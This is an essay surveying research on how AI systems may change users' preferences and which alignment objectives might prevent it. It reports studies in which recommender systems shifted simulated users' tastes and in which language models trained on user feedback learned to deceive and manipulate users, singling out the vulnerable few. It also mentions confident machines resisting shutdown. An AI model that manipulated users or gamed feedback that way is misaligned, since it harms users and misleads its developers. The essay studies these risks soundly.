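A developer cannot tell from a high rating whether the system did what the user wanted, deceived her into believing it had, or changed what she wanted. Under the preference utilitarian's formula, deceiving the user is a failure, but giving her a new preference and satisfying it is a success. Evidence that AI systems can gain approval by deceiving people is therefore different from evidence that they change people's preferences.

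Carroll and three co-authors studied changes of preference in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommender systems on simulated users whose preferences could shift in response to what they saw. One system simply maximised its reward, while another had a penalty for shifting preferences. The results below are for systems trained with access to the simulation's true model of the users, and judge the recommendations by three sets of preferences:

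| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the system influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system without a penalty does better in the top row, but it is almost worthless by the users' original preferences. The pattern was similar for systems trained on an estimated model of the users. Without a penalty, the system scored 6.40 by the shifted preferences and −1.24 by the original ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.48 by the shifted preferences and 5.61 by the original ones.

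These results confirm that the incentive in Bob's case can affect what a system learns. They do not measure how easily real people change, because the researchers decided how their simulated users would react. Random recommendations are still a useful comparison, since people's tastes would shift somewhat anyway, and the system without a penalty also did badly by that standard.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

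This makes the behaviour hard to detect from average ratings. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them vulnerable, and honest answers get approval 70 per cent of the time. If manipulation raises approval among the 20 to 100 per cent, overall approval rises only to 70.6 per cent. A developer would barely notice the change, but training would still reward the manipulation. The researchers again decided how many users were vulnerable, so the experiment shows that training can find such people, but not how common they are. It is also mainly evidence that systems game their feedback, rather than that they change preferences, because a user who gives a good rating after a chatbot lies to her may still want exactly what she wanted before.

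*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites three experiments that measured persuasion more directly, in real people. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found in a randomised experiment that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the people it addressed. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

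The last result is the best evidence of lasting influence among these studies, and it is the reverse of Bob's story, since the AI talked people out of conspiracy theories. But it concerns beliefs rather than preferences. A person who stops believing that a vaccine is a plot may start wanting the vaccine without any change in her underlying wish to stay healthy. An advocate of informed preferences would welcome that change. Views on policy are closer to preferences, since someone may favour a policy for its own sake, but a shift measured in a writing experiment may reflect new information or a passing mood.

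Simulations have shown that training can reward a system for changing its users, and experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions, in one case for months. Neither result establishes that an assistant has lastingly changed its users' intrinsic preferences, meaning what they want for its own sake. Researchers would need to follow people for a long time and compare them with similar people who did not use the assistant. Carroll and colleagues build such a comparison into their definition of influence, which says that a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Researchers would also have to separate intrinsic preferences from beliefs and moods, which the usual methods of estimating rewards do not do.

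### A model of a whole population

An assistant can also influence people by keeping them as they are. Tomašev and colleagues explore this in a mathematical model they published in July 2026. Each simulated person has a set of values V and an assistant with an estimate M of those values. The model also includes a set of values E that would serve people best under current social conditions. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the person's present values:

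new M = M + λ(V − M)

The person's values move partly towards the assistant's estimate, with strength α, and partly towards what conditions favour, with strength w:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The full model adds random exploration and a pull towards neighbours' values. The main simulations follow 1,000 people for 10,000 steps. M reflects what a person valued in the past, so the assistant holds her back when conditions change. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures how much the assistant influences its user.

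If E moves at a steady speed v, a person without neighbours eventually follows it at a fixed distance:

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's standard values of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence, 0.08 if α is 0.1, and 0.24 if α is 0.5. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag at α = 0.5 would fall to 0.08.

People in the model keep using their assistants despite this, because they judge an assistant by how well it matches their own values, and the distance between V and M is only v/λ = 0.02, however strong the influence. By the paper's formula for use, a person would still rely on the assistant more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation of a large, sudden change in conditions, the population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted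 and kept using its assistants.

The effect is greater if social conditions depend on what people value. Suppose institutions adjust to people's average values as quickly as people adjust to conditions. If assistants have no influence, conditions then change at half the speed they would if they didn't depend on values. That fraction falls to a third when α equals λ, and to a seventh when α = 0.5.

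This result comes from a model, with no data from real users, and depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues measure how well people do by how close their values, or their assistant's estimate of those values, are to E. A person who keeps her old values and gets everything she wants can therefore count as badly off. A preference utilitarian would reject that measure because it judges people's values by a standard they may not share.

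The assistant in the model also knows nothing about changing conditions that its user doesn't already know. Since its estimate always trails her values, it can only slow her down. The paper proves that under steady change, any increase in the assistant's influence makes things worse. A real assistant might also help her learn. If an assistant with α = 0.1 doubled the rate at which she learned from her surroundings, from 0.05 to 0.1, her lag would be 0.04, the same as if the assistant had neither influenced nor taught her.

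## What AI researchers propose to aim at when preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant, for the sake of her health, to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or ignore an instruction she gave for exactly this situation. More information about Alice may not help, because each request reflects what she really wanted when she made it. The assistant's designers have to decide which preferences it should serve.

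### The preferences people started with

One proposal is for an AI to learn what a person wants at the start and keep serving those preferences even if hers later change. Alice's assistant would refuse to order the fast food. It also seems to have no reason to manipulate her, since changing her opinions can't raise its score.

Serving the preferences people have at the start works badly for those who start in a bad state. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will bring him back to those beliefs if he starts to abandon them. Having the system relearn preferences every few months would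 help people who have changed their minds, but people whom the system has kept from changing will repeat what they said before.

A fixed standard can even give the assistant a reason to change people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it and rate each step of that life at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should get him writing and keep him at it however miserable he is. Rabinowicz's object view also judges every situation by one fixed set of preferences. It faces a similar complaint, that the town might keep the orchard against the wishes of everyone there who cares.

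### The preferences people have now

"Serve what people want" can also mean serving whatever they want at the time, just as an order to protect the mayor can mean protecting whoever holds the office, not only the present mayor. On this reading, Alice gets her fast food. The case for this reading is strongest over long periods, since few people would want machines to enforce the moral opinions of 1800, and our descendants may feel the same about ours. But it reduces privacy, because the assistant has to keep observing people to find out what they want.

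The main objection is that this aim gives a system an incentive to change what people want, the same incentive that led a system to convert Bob. If designers train Alice's assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content, but the outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

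A designer can reply that an assistant need not plan for people's future preferences. At each moment, it could do whatever best satisfies the person's current preferences, and it would then gain nothing by making her easier to please. But on the figures in Carroll and colleagues, such an assistant would push the ambitious Derek into poetry, let him stop once he hated it, and push him back into it when his ambition returned. The cycle would repeat, as it did in the town whose residents always wanted a different policy from the one in force.

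### Staying uncertain about what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a definite objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that a machine's only aim should be to realise people's preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that it should treat human behaviour as evidence about them.

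Uncertainty about what people want gives the machine a reason to let them correct it. Suppose an assistant could rearrange Ana's week. It assigns a 60 per cent chance to her valuing this at 10 and a 40 per cent chance to her valuing it at −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking her first, and going ahead only if she agrees, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An assistant that was certain of her preferences would gain nothing by asking. For the same reason, an uncertain machine may let people switch it off when a confident one would resist.

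This calculation assumes that Ana already has a preference for the assistant to discover. If the assistant can word the question so attractively that she is sure to want the change with strength 10, asking that way is worth 10 instead of 6. Russell warned that systems built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Better knowledge would not remove this danger. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every attitude a person might come to have and what would produce it, and they still find no neat solution.

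It is also doubtful how much a machine can learn about someone's preferences from her behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same behaviour may come from someone who pursues her preferences imperfectly or from someone who systematically acts against them, and that favouring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably show which is right (cited in Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

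A designer might make the system uncertain about which preferences count, too. Suppose it gives equal weight to Bob's original ratings and to the ratings he would give as a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −1,000 by the first set and 1,000 by the second, an average of 0. Leaving him alone scores 100 and −1,000, an average of −450, so the system should convert him. It would leave him alone only if it were at least 65 per cent confident that his original ratings were right, and nothing in Bob's behaviour could justify that confidence.

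Russell suggested looking at people's preferences about the processes that change their preferences. Someone might want to be open to argument but not to hypnosis, without favouring any particular result. This could rule out much manipulation. But unless it had some further reason not to, a machine could first remove these preferences, just as Zinke suggested that Ann's parents first remove her wish that nobody interfere.

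### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI aim at coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. "Coherent" refers to agreement among these improved versions of people. The AI should act where they would largely agree, and it should need less agreement to hold back than to go ahead. This aim avoids freezing today's opinions. It also removes the direct reward for making Alice easier to satisfy, because the AI no longer aims to satisfy the preferences she actually comes to have.

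Carroll and colleagues compare the proposal with ideal observer theory in ethics, which holds that things should be evaluated as a fully informed, impartial and calm observer would evaluate them. The proposal therefore shares the problems of idealised preferences, such as which ideal to choose and why an actual person should care about it. Roderick Firth, who developed the theory, thought the observer would have to be omniscient. In practice, no one can give ratings in that condition, so the AI would have to infer the observer's ratings from ordinary people's feedback, which would require an accurate account of how their biases and moods distort what they say.

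Changing preferences cause a more specific difficulty, because people would change their minds many times as they developed further together. Suppose the AI predicts what Bob would think after another hundred years of reading. He might reach one view if he read scientists first and another if he read conspiracy theorists first. To choose between these predictions, the AI has to know which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to guide the extrapolation, but Bob's wishes may also depend on what he reads first. If the predictions disagree too much, the proposal is that the AI should do little. This is safer, but it may mean that the proposal gives no guidance in the cases where people disagree most.

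### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues formalise eight objectives, including versions of most of these proposals. The table shows the results when Bob starts as he is now, Derek starts out ambitious, and the system plans far enough ahead for converting Bob to be worthwhile.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total ratings, judging each step by the person's attitudes at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
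| Final reward | Total ratings of every step by the attitudes he has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | Total ratings by the attitudes he had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Natural shifts reward | Total ratings by the attitudes he would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
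| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only using plans that leave his attitudes to develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The rating of the next step only, by his current attitudes | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write |
| Privileged reward | Total ratings by one set of attitudes that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
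| ParetoUD | No single total: the plan must be at least as good as inaction by every set of attitudes he could come to have, and no other such plan may improve on it by one set without being worse by another | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Under final reward, the assistant stops pushing Derek at the last step so that he has his ambition back when he judges the whole.

Diana has an AI trainer that could nudge her to exercise. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so only privileged reward can nudge her without converting him. It does so only if the designers pick the attitudes of the energetic Diana and the original Bob, which means they have made the judgement themselves. Three of the objectives that protect Bob also push Derek into a life he will hate.

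Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave all three people alone, but this caution can also rule out worthwhile influence. Constrained real-time reward forbids a tutor's lessons if they would give a pupil a love of mathematics that she would not otherwise have had. ParetoUD allows the lessons if the pupil's present and later attitudes both favour them, but it forbids the nudges to Diana because she rates them worse than inaction when she is tired.

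Even ParetoUD can permit influence that looks unwelcome. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. His AI can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He now scores drinking two units at 0 and drinking one at −1. Once anxious, he would still prefer drinking two to drinking one, so ParetoUD recommends making him anxious. Yet he would then rate his life at −5, down from −1 now. The change is better under Bykvist's principle of Dominance, because the man prefers its result by either set of attitudes. It is worse by Bykvist's own standard, which compares the ratings people give their lives while living them.

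The cautious objectives also need a definition of doing nothing. That is easy to define for Diana's trainer, but a video site has to show its users something. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a system that often does nothing or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

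### Standards for the system's role

The proposals so far all aim at preferences of some kind, an approach Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and differ between contexts. Matching preferences may work for narrow tasks, but it is unclear what that would mean for a general assistant. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

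Roles provide information that the ratings of Bob and Diana leave out. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging tired clients, but a news service's job does not include turning readers into conspiracy theorists. A teacher may change what her pupils care about in ways that would be wrong for a salesman.

The appeal to agreement draws on contractualism, a family of moral theories that base principles on what people could agree to. But what people agree to depends on what they want at the time. Everyone in the town with the car-free centre would have voted against the centre before it was introduced and for it afterwards. If AI assistants influenced people's views before a vote on how assistants may behave, the companies that made the assistants might get the rules they wanted. The poor women whom Sen and Nussbaum described might also agree to bad terms because they had stopped hoping for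 better ones.

Contractualists can answer that agreement counts only under fair conditions, where people are informed and free from pressure. This excludes the rigged vote, but it relies either on idealised preferences or on a standard of fairness that doesn't come from preferences. A more practical answer is that public agreement among people with opposing interests is harder to manipulate than one user's ratings. If the standards are set before training and trainers judge the system by them, the system also gains nothing by winning over an individual user. Agreement can therefore remove the incentive in Bob's case. It protects less well against a slow shift in a whole population's opinions, because the people renegotiating the standards would be the ones whose opinions had shifted.

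### Which changes are legitimate

In the online series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement applies to the therapy chatbot, which harms its patient by keeping him as he is.

Ammann judges a change in preferences by how it comes about, not by the values that result. In one example, a man who suspects that he is missing something in jazz listens to it attentively for weeks and comes to love it. In another, a woman comes to love it because a cult subjects her to drugs and psychological pressure. They end up with the same harmless taste, but he directed the process and could have stopped at any point. Ammann therefore suggests that the legitimacy of a change depends on how far people determine the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. A taste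 for jazz picked up from a recommender system falls in between. The listener could have closed the app, but never set out to like jazz, and the company's interest was mainly commercial. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point and accepts that it doesn't settle every case.

The criterion explains why practising until one enjoys opera differs from taking a pill. But a skilful persuader can remove people's wish to stop while leaving them able to. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he can still close the app but no longer wants to. The criterion therefore has to apply early, while he still has his old attitudes. It also seems too strict about Ann's parents, who steer her towards painting without her choosing it. Preference utilitarians also face Zinke's worry again, because their theory gives self-determination no value of its own.

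A designer who isn't committed to that theory could adopt the criterion because users want it. In a survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human", while others worried about bias. The other 82 per cent would not necessarily accept such influence. Respondents sometimes attached conditions to their wishes. For example, an AI should never sound human unless someone asks it to. This suggests that they care about consent as well as the kind of behaviour.

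Even with a good criterion, a system has to work out what kind of change it is observing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. Suppose a woman favours one option in six of her first ten choices and nine of her next ten. If she was gradually forming a considered view, designers should give more weight to the later choices and put her preference for the option at about 90 per cent. If she was wavering at random, the overall 75 per cent is a better estimate. The choices are the same in both cases, so designers need evidence about why her answers changed.

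### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should measure this influence and limit it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The system should try to improve a person's well-being, which they take to include objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. It must also respect five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

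- **Inner coherence:** the conflict between a person's layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person does not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system does not, on average, increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.
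- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of her preferences, the more it protects her ability to shape her own future.

Bob's case differs from Diana's in epistemic integrity, because conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, whereas a trainer can encourage Diana without telling her anything untrue. The eight objectives cannot capture this difference because they rely on ratings that combine beliefs with preferences.

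Other constraints are weak on their own. Requiring that a person endorse the change afterward doesn't protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he endorses what the system did to him. Requiring coherence doesn't protect the unwilling addict, because a system could reduce his inner conflict by ending his craving or by making him happy to be an addict. Kanwal and Tran cite Frankfurt on long-term commitments, but coherence alone doesn't determine which level of desire should change.

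Bounded influence should prevent the worst of this. Let Δₜ be the distance at step t between the preferences the person is expected to have and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. The system must then satisfy

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B  and  Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

where B is the total budget and δ the limit for one step. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an app raises Diana's interest in exercise, on a ten-point scale, from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and 6 over four weeks. If her interest would otherwise have stayed at 2, the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. If the baseline is a human trainer who would have raised it to 3, 4, 4 and 5, they add up to only 2. With a budget of 5, the app is acceptable only by the second comparison.

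Under the formula, a lasting change also uses up part of the budget every week, so a permanent shift of only 0.1 would exceed a budget of 5 within a year. The limit δ restricts how far preferences are from the baseline at any one time, however slowly they got there, although it is meant to restrict how fast they change. Because the formula compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to push someone's politics far to the left or far to the right might appear to have no influence.

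Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without any intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Without the system, the village girl who has stopped wanting to go to school would still not want to go, so any attempt to revive her interest would count as influence under the limits. To choose a baseline in which she still wants to go, the designers would have to decide that her original preference was better.

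The paper presents the framework as a sketch and reports no experiments. It leaves the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits for later work. It also suggests that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool people use briefly could rely on a simpler model of their preferences than a personalised assistant they use for years.
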